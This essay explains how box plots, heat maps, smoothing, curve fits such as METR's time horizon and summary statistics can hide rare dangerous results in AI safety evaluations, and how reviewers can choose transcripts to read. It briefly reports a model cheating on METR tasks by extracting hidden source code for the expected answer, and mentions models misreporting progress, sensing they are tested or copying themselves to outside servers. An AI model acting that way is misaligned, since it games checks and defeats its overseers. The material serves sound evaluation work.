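A box plot reduces a set of scores to a few positions. In the usual version, the box runs from the first quartile (the value that a quarter of the scores fall at or below) to the third quartile, with a line at the median. Lines called whiskers extend to the furthest scores within 1.5 box lengths of the box, and any scores beyond the whiskers appear as separate dots. A box takes little space, so a reviewer can compare the middle scores of 20 models side by side.

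Matejka and Fitzmaurice (2017) showed in *Same Stats, Different Graphs* that a box plot can hide differences in how scores are distributed. Their program moves the points in a data set by small random amounts, favouring moves towards a chosen shape, and keeps a change only if certain statistics stay the same to two decimal places. Starting from a bell-shaped set of scores, they produced five others with the same box plot, including some with scores pushed to one side or out to the edges.

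This is possible because the quartiles fix roughly how many results lie in each section of the plot, but not where within it they lie. The top section matters most in a safety evaluation. In this invented example, a judge model rates 100 responses from each of two models.

| Rating | Responses from Model C | Responses from Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 39 | 20 |
| 10 | 1 | 20 |

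The box plots for Model C and Model D both have a box from 2 to 6, a median of 4 and an upper whisker that ends at 10, but Model D gave the most alarming kind of response 20 times as often.

The data sets that Weissgerber and colleagues constructed show the weakness of bar graphs, though they are sometimes cited against box plots too. The researchers recommend box plots as one of the better alternatives when a sample is large enough. *When One Shape Does Not Fit All*, an essay on graphs in psychology, gives an example of two conditions whose means are practically equal, so a bar graph shows no difference between them. A box plot shows that the scores in one condition vary more, but only a histogram shows that they vary more because they form two separate groups.

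Box plots of whole-number ratings can also be misleading. For Model B, both quartiles and the median are 1, so the box collapses to a line. All 25 ratings of 9 are outliers plotted at the same point and look like one dot. Model A never scored above 3, but it has a visible box from 1 to 3 and could easily seem more worrying than Model B.

Box plots also need enough data. They summarize scores with five numbers, so they don't condense a set of only five. In very large sets, a separate dot doesn't necessarily mark an unusual score. If 10,000 scores follow a bell curve, about 70 of them fall beyond the whiskers. *Replacing bar graphs of continuous data with more informative graphics* recommends individual dots for small data sets, dots combined with a box or violin plot for medium ones, and box plots, violin plots or histograms for large ones. For judge ratings, a histogram seems the safest of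 these because it shows how many results are at the top of the scale.

### Heat maps of items and models

A heat map shows whether two models fail on the same items, which none of the charts so far does. It is a grid with a row for each model and a column for each item, and the colour of each cell represents the score. It works for perhaps a few hundred items. With 3,600 items on a screen 1,920 pixels wide, each column gets about half a pixel, so the software has to merge or drop columns, and a single dangerous answer can disappear.

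The order of the rows and columns affects whether a reviewer can see a pattern. In the next invented example, four models each receive eight dangerous requests, and a 1 means the model refused.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Item 7 | Item 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
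| H | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each model refused three requests, so their success rates are equal. The grid looks like noise. Here are the same results with similar rows and columns next to each other.

| Model | Item 2 | Item 5 | Item 7 | Item 1 | Item 6 | Item 3 | Item 8 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
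| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No model refused requests 2, 5 or 7. Models E and G have the same weaknesses as each other, and so do F and H. With real data, a reviewer would check what those three requests have in common. They might all use the same trick, or the scoring software might be marking good refusals as failures.

Sorting by total score is simpler and would also have grouped those three requests, which all total zero. It wouldn't have separated the other two groups, because items 1, 3, 6 and 8 each total two. Inspect Viz, the plotting library for UK AISI's Inspect software, sorts by total. Meridian Labs' *Scores Heatmap* explains that sorting matters because it groups the colours along both axes. The *heatmap plot* in SHAP, a software library for explaining a model's predictions, instead sorts by similarity, so that cases with the same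 prediction for the same reason appear together. A reviewer can sort by total to find items that every model fails, and by similarity to find weaknesses that only some models share.

### Small multiples

Small multiples are copies of one simple chart, each showing a different group of results on the same axes. With one histogram per topic, a reviewer might notice that only surveillance has runs at the top of the scale. A single histogram of all topics would have mixed those runs in with the rest.

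Splitting results by group can reverse a conclusion. Matejka and Fitzmaurice created two scatter plots with the same strong positive correlation overall (0.81). In one, the points form several bands, and the correlation within every band is negative. Suppose each band were a topic, and the axes were conversation length and how concerning the conversation was. In the combined chart, longer conversations would look more concerning, but within each topic they would be less concerning.

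The number of panels limits this kind of display more than the number of points does. Dividing 2,000 runs among 40 topics leaves 50 per panel, and a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs would be absent from most panels. Readers also have to remember what they saw in one panel when they look at the next. People in the medical trials understood two options better than four, which suggests that a reviewer may not take in 40 panels. It therefore helps to place the panels with the most high scores first.

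Even a large evaluation can have few results for each behaviour. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models for 809 desirable or harmful behaviours in 48,540 simulated conversations, which comes to six conversations per behaviour for each model. A panel showing one model's results for one behaviour would need dots, because six results are too few for a histogram.

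### From a dot to its transcript

A score of 9 shows a reviewer which example to examine but not what happened in it. According to UK AISI, transcript analysis can reveal why a model succeeded or failed, as well as how often. For example, a failure may be a bug or a refusal. Transcripts can also show whether a model misreported its progress or left out important information.

Most tools for viewing per-example scores let a reviewer start with an overview, filter it to the interesting results, and open one of them. In the viewer that UK AISI describes in *Log Viewer*, the overview is a list of items with the model's answers and scores. A reviewer can show only the incorrect answers, or sort the list so that all runs of the same item appear together, which helps explain why a model succeeds on one run and fails on the next. Clicking an entry opens the full exchange of messages, the explanation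 of the score and other recorded details.

Reading the transcripts behind a heat map can expose faults in the scoring. UK AISI gives the example of software that treats "1,242" and "1242.00" as different answers. In a heat map, an item scored this way might appear as a column that every model failed, and only the transcripts would show that the models were right.

The list doesn't show how the scores are distributed, but charts can. Inspect Viz has eight ready-made plots, according to Meridian Labs' *Views*. Six show aggregate scores, such as bars for each model, and one shows which tools a model used at each turn. Only the *Sample Heatmap* shows the score for every item, though developers can build other charts from the library's components.

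Meridian Labs explains that Inspect Viz can also link its charts to the transcripts. Once an evaluator has published the logs, the pop-up label on a dot or cell can link to the item, or even to a particular message in the transcript. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues apply the same idea on a public website, where readers can trace an overall ranking back to individual behaviours and conversations. A regulator who doubts an average can then check it without asking the developer for access.

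Filtering by score finds only what the original scoring measured. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* describes a tool that searches thousands of transcripts for something new, such as signs that the model knew it was being tested. The tool can match fixed text patterns or ask an AI model a question about the transcripts. Because that AI model can be wrong, users can label some transcripts by hand and compare its answers with theirs. According to NIST, a joint paper by UK AISI, NIST and other evaluators recommends designing and validating such searches in repeated rounds. Scout's documentation also advises people to explore the transcripts before automating anything, so that they know what questions to ask.

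All of these tools assume some technical skill, at least from the person who sets them up. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) is designed for domain experts and compliance officers as well as engineers, so it runs in a web browser and requires no programming. One view shows the probability the model gave to each word or part of a word, so a reader can see where the model's confidence was lower. The tool can also combine the verdicts of several judge models, which reduces the influence of any one judge's bias. Some of its metrics run entirely on the organization's own server, but using a judge model means sending text to an outside provider. The researchers checked 18 of the tool's calculations against standard software, which is evidence that its numbers are right, but this doesn't show that compliance officers make better decisions with them.

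### What happened when engineers used an overview

In *Calibrating Trustworthiness*, Coscia, Duwal and colleagues (2026) tested how an overview affects people's judgement, in education rather than safety. Over a year, they worked with learning engineers, who develop educational technology, on a display for comparing two AI responses to the same student. The engineers wanted a simple overview that marked whether each response had a problem, with details available on request. They also made clear that they wouldn't act on a warning they couldn't check, so the final display highlighted the words behind a warning when someone opened its explanation.

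Twelve engineers then chose the better response in each of 30 pairs, with the display shown for half of them. Agreement between the engineers was 0.49 with the display and 0.40 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Both figures are below 0.67, the usual minimum for reliable ratings. With so few people and pairs, the improvement could be due to chance. Even if it is real, it doesn't show that the choices got better, because people who see the same warnings may agree by following them.

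Several engineers used the number of warnings as a shortcut, and on average the engineers leaned towards the response with fewer warnings when the display was present. But the uncertainty ranges for the two conditions overlapped, so the difference wasn't significant by the researchers' own standard. Other engineers ignored warnings that seemed unrelated to their instructions. The set of instructions that produced the most warnings was the clear favourite without the display, and it still tied for first place when the display was present.

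More surprisingly, ten of the twelve engineers looked at the overview last, although the designers had intended it to come first. They read the responses before it, and often used it only if they couldn't decide. A safety reviewer with thousands of transcripts can't read them all first and has to use the overview to choose which to read, so errors in it matter more. The engineers also lost confidence in measures quickly. One stopped trusting several of them after disagreeing with how they had been calculated, and another said that a single wrong example makes trust hard to gain.

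Four of the twelve participants had helped design the display, and the task involved only two responses at a time. The study is therefore better evidence about how people use warnings and details than about how well they find a rare problem in a large set.

### Which transcripts to read

Nobody can read every transcript, so someone has to choose which ones to read. A random sample is the simplest choice and gives a fair estimate of how common a behaviour is, but it easily misses rare behaviour. If a behaviour appears in 2% of transcripts, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of missing it completely. To reduce that risk to 5%, a reviewer would have to read 149 transcripts. For a behaviour that appears in one transcript in a thousand, the number rises to about 3,000.

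Reading the highest-scoring transcripts first is far more efficient if the judge model detects the behaviour. If it doesn't, the reviewer may never see the behaviour, and judge models do make mistakes. When outside experts reviewed some of the ImpactBench conversations, the majority of them agreed with the automated judge in 83% of cases. Reading only the top-scoring transcripts also can't show how common a behaviour is, because they are selected for being the worst cases.

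Suppose an evaluation has produced 2,000 transcripts and the reviewer has time to read 50. A stratified sample is a compromise in which the reviewer divides the transcripts into bands by score and reads a random selection from each.

| Judge's rating | Transcripts | Read in a random sample (on average) | Read if highest scores come first | Read in a stratified sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 | 20 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
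| 4–6 | 100 | 2.5 | 30 | 15 |
| 1–3 | 1,880 | 47 | 0 | 15 |

The random sample would probably contain at most one of the 20 most alarming transcripts. Reading from the top down would leave the lowest band, which holds 94% of the transcripts, unexamined. The stratified sample includes all 20 and some of the rest.

Reading transcripts from each score band also lets the reviewer estimate the overall rate, as long as each band is weighted by its size. Suppose the reviewer confirms dangerous behaviour in 16 of the 20 top transcripts, 3 of the 15 read from the middle band and none of the 15 read from the bottom. Three out of 15 is 20%, which suggests about 20 cases among the 100 transcripts in the middle band. Adding the 16 at the top gives 36 cases in 2,000 transcripts, or 1.8%. Dividing the 19 confirmed cases by the 50 transcripts read would give 38%, which is far too high.

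The bottom band is the weak point. If one in ten of its transcripts contained behaviour that the judge missed, there would be 188 such cases, and a reviewer who read 15 transcripts at random would still have a 21% chance of finding none. Reading the 47 in the random sample would reduce that chance to less than 1%. A reviewer who distrusts the judge should therefore read more transcripts from the bottom band, and one who has already checked the judge carefully can read fewer.

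No published experiment seems to have compared these three approaches with safety reviewers, so the case for stratified sampling rests on arithmetic. Current software makes this sampling fairly easy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has a tool that lets users select transcripts by score, model or whether the run succeeded. Inspect Scout can also filter transcripts, shuffle them and limit their number, so a reviewer could use it to draw a random selection from each band.

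## What does smoothing show and hide?

Before picking transcripts by score, a reviewer needs to see how the scores are distributed. Plotting software often draws the distribution as a smooth curve. Smoothing blends each result with its neighbours, which removes random bumps and makes patterns easier to see. But it can also hide a small group of dangerous responses or suggest scores that no response received. The same happens when developers average results over the course of training or evaluators fit a curve to results on tasks of different lengths.

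### Density curves

To draw a density curve, the software places a small hill, called a kernel, over each score and adds the hills together. For n scores x₁ to xₙ, the height of the curve at a point x is

f(x) = (1 / nh) × [K((x − x₁) / h) + … + K((x − xₙ) / h)]

K is the shape of the hill, usually the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, K(u) = e^(−u²/2) / √(2π). The bandwidth, h, sets the hill's width. For a Gaussian, h is the standard deviation, so about two-thirds of each score's weight falls within h of that score. The total area under the smoothed curve is 1, and the area over any range of scores represents the share of results in that range. The height alone doesn't give a share, so the numbers on the vertical axis mean little to most readers.

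Model B, from the earlier example, had 175 ratings of 1 and 25 ratings of 9. With a bandwidth of 1, its curve correctly has a tall peak at 1 and a low one at 9. But half of each hill centred on 1 lies below 1, the lowest possible score, so about 44% of the area under the curve is there. Another 2% is above 10, the highest possible score.

Model B's second peak disappears at a bandwidth of about 2.5. At a bandwidth of 4, its two groups of scores form a single peak near 1 with a long slope to the right, so its responses seem to become steadily rarer as they become more concerning. About 11% of Model A's curve lies above 7 at this bandwidth, although the model never scored above 3. About 14% of Model B's curve lies above 7, compared with 12.5% of its actual scores.

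A very narrow bandwidth smooths too little, so a plot of continuous scores, such as run times, shows many small peaks that reflect only which runs happened to occur.

Most people let their software choose the bandwidth. R, a widely used statistics language, sets it by default with a rule of thumb called Silverman's rule. *Looks Good To Me* (Correll, Li and colleagues, 2018) points out that this rule assumes the scores form one bell-shaped group, so it can smooth too much when they form two.

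A density curve also hides how many results it represents. At the same bandwidth, eight responses, seven rated 1 and one rated 9, would give the same curve as Model B's 200 responses.

### Histogram bins

Wide histogram bins have a similar effect, because a bar doesn't show where in its bin the scores lie. Here are Model B's ratings in bins of three widths.

| Ratings per bin | Height of each bar, from low ratings to high |
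|---|---|
| 1 | 175, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 25, 0 |
| 2 | 175, 0, 0, 0, 25 |
| 5 | 175, 25 |

With five ratings per bin, the gap between the two groups disappears. The second bar covers ratings 6 to 10, so a reviewer whose threshold is 7 can't tell whether all 25 responses are past it or none are.

### Remedies

Software can stop a density curve at the ends of the scale, but simply cutting it off distorts the proportions. If a program cuts Model B's curve (with a bandwidth of 1) at 1 and 10 and rescales the rest to an area of 1, the high group's share rises from 12.5% to about 19%. The share rises because the cut removes half the weight of the ratings of 1 but only 16% of the weight of the ratings of 9.

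A bounded kernel avoids this by keeping each score's full weight inside the scale. One such method, reflection, folds the part of the curve beyond each limit back inside. Model B's reflected curve has nothing below 1, but 28% of its area still lies between 2 and 7, where the model had no ratings. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* also warns that some common plotting methods originated in comparisons of continuous variables, so they vary in how well they handle discrete values, and some may not work when the values have sharp limits.

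Drawing the raw scores under a smoothed curve lets a reader check the curve against them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Data on Display* gives an example of two groups of 100 whose means differ by only 0.03 standard deviations. A density curve with a tick for each score (a rug plot) suggests that one group contains two subgroups. Whole-number ratings need printed counts or jitter instead, because ticks for identical ratings overlap.

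The caption should state the bandwidth, and whoever makes the chart should also try half and double that value. Model B's second peak is visible at bandwidths of 1 and 2 but not at 4, so a reviewer who saw all three charts would know that the number of visible peaks depends on the bandwidth.

Judge ratings from 1 to 10 are usually best shown without smoothing. One bar per rating shows everything a density curve does, without adding scores between or beyond the real ones.

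### Do readers notice what a chart hides?

Correll and colleagues tested whether people can spot flaws in a set of scores by looking at a chart. Each trial was a line-up of 20 small charts of the same type. Nineteen showed clean samples of 50 points from the same bell curve, and one showed a sample with a planted flaw. The flaw was a gap where points were missing, a spike of points with an identical value, or a clump of outliers at one end. It affected 10, 15 or 20 points.

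The charts were histograms, density curves or dot plots (a single row of partly transparent dots), each shown at one of three settings. The researchers recruited 32 people online and excluded two who got none of the practice trials right. Each participant saw all 81 combinations of flaw, size, chart and setting. Someone guessing would have been right 5% of the time.

| Chart | Correct, all flaws | Correct, gaps | Correct, outliers |
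|---|---|---|---|
| Density curve | 57% | 44% | 64% |
| Dot plot | 48% | 47% | 42% |
| Histogram | 41% | 26% | 40% |

Overall, people picked the flawed chart in 49% of trials, even though the flaw affected at least 10 of the 50 points and the researchers had told them which kind of flaw to look for. Spikes were easiest to find (59%) and gaps hardest (39%). Individual accuracy ranged from 11% to 85%.

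The settings mattered as much as the type of chart. People found gaps 7% of the time with seven histogram bins, the number a common default rule recommends, and 36% of the time with 14 bins. When ten of the 50 points had the same value, people found the flawed sample 35% of the time with an oversmoothed density curve and 85% with faint dots.

No bandwidth was best for everything. Narrow bandwidths made spikes stand out, but wide ones helped people find outliers, because a wide bandwidth turns a distant clump into a broad, separate hump.

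The researchers also wrote a program that searches plausible-looking settings for the ones that best hide a flaw. In one example, it almost entirely hid ten identical points added to a sample of 50, in all three types of chart. A developer could deliberately hide a cluster of bad results in the same way, or do it by accident by accepting the software's defaults.

The density curve's good result in the experiment does not justify using it for judge ratings. The points in the experiment could take any value, so every histogram had to group different values together. A chart of judge ratings can give each possible rating its own bar, so it doesn't need to group them. The experiment's outliers were also far more common than most dangerous behaviour. A result that occurs once in a thousand runs is as hard to see in a density curve as in a histogram.

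The task differed from a safety review in other ways. Participants could compare the flawed sample with 19 clean ones, which a reviewer doesn't have. They also had to pick a chart every time, so the experiment can't separate flaws they missed from harmless variation they mistook for a flaw. The participants weren't experts, and Correll and colleagues think expertise could improve performance greatly. The dot plots all used faint dots, because darker ones had merged into a nearly solid line in pilot tests. Participants would probably have done worse with dot plots that used common default settings.

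### Averages over training

Developers may evaluate a model at intervals during training, using saved versions called checkpoints. The results vary by chance from one to the next. With 100 runs per checkpoint and a true rate of 5%, anything from 3 to 7 bad runs is ordinary. A moving average steadies the line by plotting the mean of the latest k results:

m(t) = [x(t) + x(t − 1) + … + x(t − k + 1)] / k

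Averaging five checkpoints cuts random variation to 45% of its size (1/√5), but it also shrinks real changes that are brief. In this invented example, a model behaves dangerously in 1% of runs except at checkpoints 4 and 5, where the rate is 21%.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rate (%) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
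| Mean of the latest five (%) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Mean of five, centred (%) | 1 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the developer has promised to pause training if the rate reaches 10%. The measured rate passes that threshold at checkpoint 4, but neither average does. With a threshold of 8%, the mean of the latest five checkpoints crosses it one checkpoint late and stays above it until checkpoint 8, three checkpoints after the last bad one.

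A centred average, which includes two checkpoints on each side, has no such delay. But it starts to rise before the score does, and it can't be fully calculated for the newest checkpoint, which is the one a reviewer has to judge during training.

An exponential moving average mixes a fixed share of the newest result with the previous average. If the newest result counts for 10%, a single checkpoint at 21% raises the line from 1% to only 3%. If the rate stays at 21%, the line takes seven checkpoints to get halfway there.

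It is safer to draw the measured rates as dots behind the average and to apply the threshold to the dots. A single checkpoint can pass the threshold by chance, so the developer should then retest that checkpoint with more runs.

### From task results to a time horizon

Fitting a curve is a stronger kind of smoothing because it forces the results into a shape that someone chose in advance. METR's time horizon is a well-known example in AI evaluation. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the results, explains that the time horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model can work on its own.

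METR starts with a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. For most of them, it pays skilled people to do the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (an average suited to quantities that vary by multiples). For the rest, it relies on estimates. The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR (2026) set out the next step in a March analysis of its own method. It fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% for short tasks towards 0% for long ones:

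p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The software finds the h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to tasks that have many similar ones in the set.

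Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 predicts a 50% chance of success on tasks about 12 hours long and an 80% chance on tasks roughly 70 minutes long. These figures imply a slope of about 0.6.

| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 94% |
| 72 minutes | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 120 hours | 20% |

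The 80% value is much shorter because the curve is shallow. If the slope were twice as steep, the value would be nearly 4 hours. A reviewer who reads "12 hours" as the length of task the model can be trusted to finish overestimates that length by a factor of ten, even if trust requires only 80% success.

The curve also hides how success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The curve alone would suggest that it had roughly a 50% chance on each of these tasks. On METR's page, readers can see the tasks as points behind the curve, coloured by success rate.

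### At the edge of the task set

The curve is most reliable where there are many tasks on both sides of the 50% point. For recent models, most tasks in the set fall below that point. METR (2026) reported in January that only 31 of its 228 tasks took 8 hours or longer, and that it had measured human times for only 5 of those. No task in the set took more than 30 hours.

Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to set an upper limit on its ability. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours and mainly reflected the limited choice of tasks. Cotra (2026), a METR employee, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she doesn't take the specific figure of 12 hours literally.

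When long tasks are scarce, results on easy tasks can move the estimate in unexpected ways. METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Although this made the model's results strictly better, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% time horizon almost doubled. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make the software fit a shallower curve. That curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, where there are few tasks to constrain the fit. With the failures removed, the curve fell more steeply and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

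A mistake in METR's own software also flattened the curve. The software penalized steep slopes, a technique called regularization that normally stops a curve from following random noise too closely. When METR removed the penalty in March 2026, the 50% time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. Before the correction, AIgazine, a news site, had reported 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6.

METR then tried other reasonable ways of doing the analysis.

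| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Other curve shapes and smoothing methods | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Only tasks that METR has not made public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 (about 7 hours) |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Allowance for errors in the human times | Perhaps 25–40% lower for Opus 4.6 |

The last figure is very uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest recorded times are likely overestimates, because chance has often inflated the highest values in noisy data.

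Most of these changes lower the 50% value, and many raise the 80% value. METR found that reasonable analysis choices generally gave results within the existing confidence intervals. It considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis, often by a factor of two in either direction. A chart with only one point per model doesn't show this uncertainty, but the confidence intervals are wide enough to cover most of it.

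In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questioned another assumption, that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Using a flexible curve to analyse 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but otherwise rises roughly as METR assumes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. He recommended reading time horizons alongside diagnostic plots that show how well human time tracks difficulty for AI models.

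### GPT-5.6 Sol and later results

A decision about scoring can matter more than the choice of curve. In an evaluation published in June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

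| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. The 270-hour figure is at least nine times the length of the longest task in the set, so it comes from the assumed shape of the curve, not from any task the model completed. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol's abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. A reviewer who saw only "11.3 hours" would not have known that a different scoring rule gives a result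 more than 20 times as high.

From May 2026, METR warned on its tracking page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

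Longer tasks should make the curve steadier, but they don't show whether it describes ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts extrapolated from METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. Choosing a better curve wouldn't fix this, because the problem is which tasks the evaluators can score.

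An evaluator can also report success rates for bands of task length instead of fitting a curve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's internal use of coding agents, estimates that between March and October success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. It also breaks success down by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for inference and serving systems. A single curve over task length could not show that difference. Bands are also a coarse form of smoothing, and each one needs enough tasks to give a stable rate. But they give no value beyond the longest tasks tested, so they can't produce an estimate like 270 hours.

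## Which summary number should stand for the scores?

A committee deciding whether to release a model often works from a summary with one figure per evaluation, and the choice of figure can determine the decision. Models A and B, from the earlier example, tied on the mean of their 200 ratings, but A does better on some other statistics calculated from the same ratings, and B does better on others.

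| Statistic | Model A | Model B | Model that looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.0 | Neither |
| Median | 2 | 1 | B |
| 80th percentile | 3 | 1 | B |
| 95th percentile | 3 | 9 | A |
| Share scoring 7 or more | 0% | 12.5% | A |
| Maximum | 3 | 9 | A |

### Matching the statistic to the question

The mean suits harms that add up. If a model wastes its users' money, ten losses of $100 are about as bad as one loss of $1,000, so the average loss is the right figure. Judge ratings rarely add up this way. Models A and B tie only because 100 mildly odd responses raise the mean as much as 25 alarming ones.

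The median describes a typical response, which is seldom what worries a safety reviewer. Even if Model B had scored 9 in 49% of its runs and 1 in the rest, its median would still be 1.

A reviewer who wants to know how often a model's scores reach a threshold needs the share of results at or above it. This is usually the best single figure when a policy sets a threshold, but it counts a 7 and a 10 the same and depends heavily on the threshold chosen. With a threshold of 3 instead of 7, Model A's share would be 50% and Model B's would still be 12.5%, so A would look four times as bad. The evaluator should therefore fix the threshold before seeing the results.

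The maximum is worth reporting when a single confirmed case would change the decision, such as a model trying to copy itself to an outside server. The number of runs and the transcript belong beside it.

A high percentile is useful when nobody has agreed on a threshold, especially for continuous measures such as cost or time. Unlike the maximum, it doesn't climb steadily as the evaluation grows. But it misses anything rarer than its cut-off, so a 99th percentile will not normally reveal a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs. It can also jump between neighbouring percentiles, as it does for Model B, whose 87th percentile is 1 and 88th is 9.

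### Interquartile means and performance profiles

Reinforcement learning researchers met the same problem when comparing algorithms on dozens of video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human. Two algorithms scored above 50 on a James Bond game. One such score raises the mean over 55 games by about 0.9, nearly the difference between random and human play. The median has the opposite fault, because an algorithm could score zero on almost half the games without changing it.

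The interquartile mean is an alternative to the mean and the median. The evaluator sorts the runs from all tasks together by score, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. A few extreme results can't dominate this average. Compared with the median, it gives more weight to the size of scores and is a steadier estimate when there are few runs.

The interquartile mean would be a poor choice for Models A and B. It is 2.0 for Model A and 1.0 for Model B, because discarding the highest 50 ratings removes all 25 of Model B's 9s. Ignoring outliers makes sense when they distort a comparison of overall skill, but a safety evaluation may be run to find them.

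Another of their measures, the optimality gap, adapts better to a scale where high scores are bad. It is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target, counting runs that beat the target as zero. The equivalent on such a scale is the average excess over a threshold. With a threshold of 7, the average excess is 0 for Model A and 0.25 for Model B. If Model B's 25 worst responses had scored 10 instead of 9, the share above the threshold would have stayed the same, but the average excess would have risen to 0.375.

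However, definitions of the gap vary. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022), which adopted much of this toolkit, describes it as the proportion of runs that miss the target, which is a different quantity. A report that uses the term should therefore define it.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend showing a performance profile, which gives the share of runs above every possible score. For N runs on each of M tasks, the height of the line at score s is

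F(s) = (number of runs that score above s) / (M × N)

This is the cumulative plot turned upside down, and the lines for Models A and B cross at a score of 3.

The statistics rank the models differently because the lines cross. If one model's line were never below the other's, the mean, the median, every percentile and every threshold would place that model first or tied. When the lines cross, the order can depend on which part of the distribution a statistic uses. Agarwal and colleagues found that profiles often cross when there are many tasks. On the 55 games, the ranking of published algorithms changed with the choice of statistic.

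### Success once, on average or every time

When a model attempts each task several times, the usual figure is mean success, the share of all runs that pass. Two models can have the same mean success even if one is less consistent on each task. Suppose Models P and Q attempt 100 tasks ten times each. Model P passes each task in five of its ten runs, while Model Q passes 50 tasks every time and never passes the other 50. Both have a mean success rate of 50%.

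Two other measures separate them. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k and gives formulas for estimating both. If a task has c successes in n runs, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The evaluator calculates the value for each task and averages over the tasks.

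| k | Model P, pass@k | Model P, pass^k | Model Q, pass@k | Model Q, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 78% | 22% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

For a dangerous capability, pass@k is usually the right measure, because an attacker can often retry. If the tasks were break-ins, Model P would eventually succeed at all 100 and Model Q at only half. The value of k should reflect how many attempts an attacker could make.

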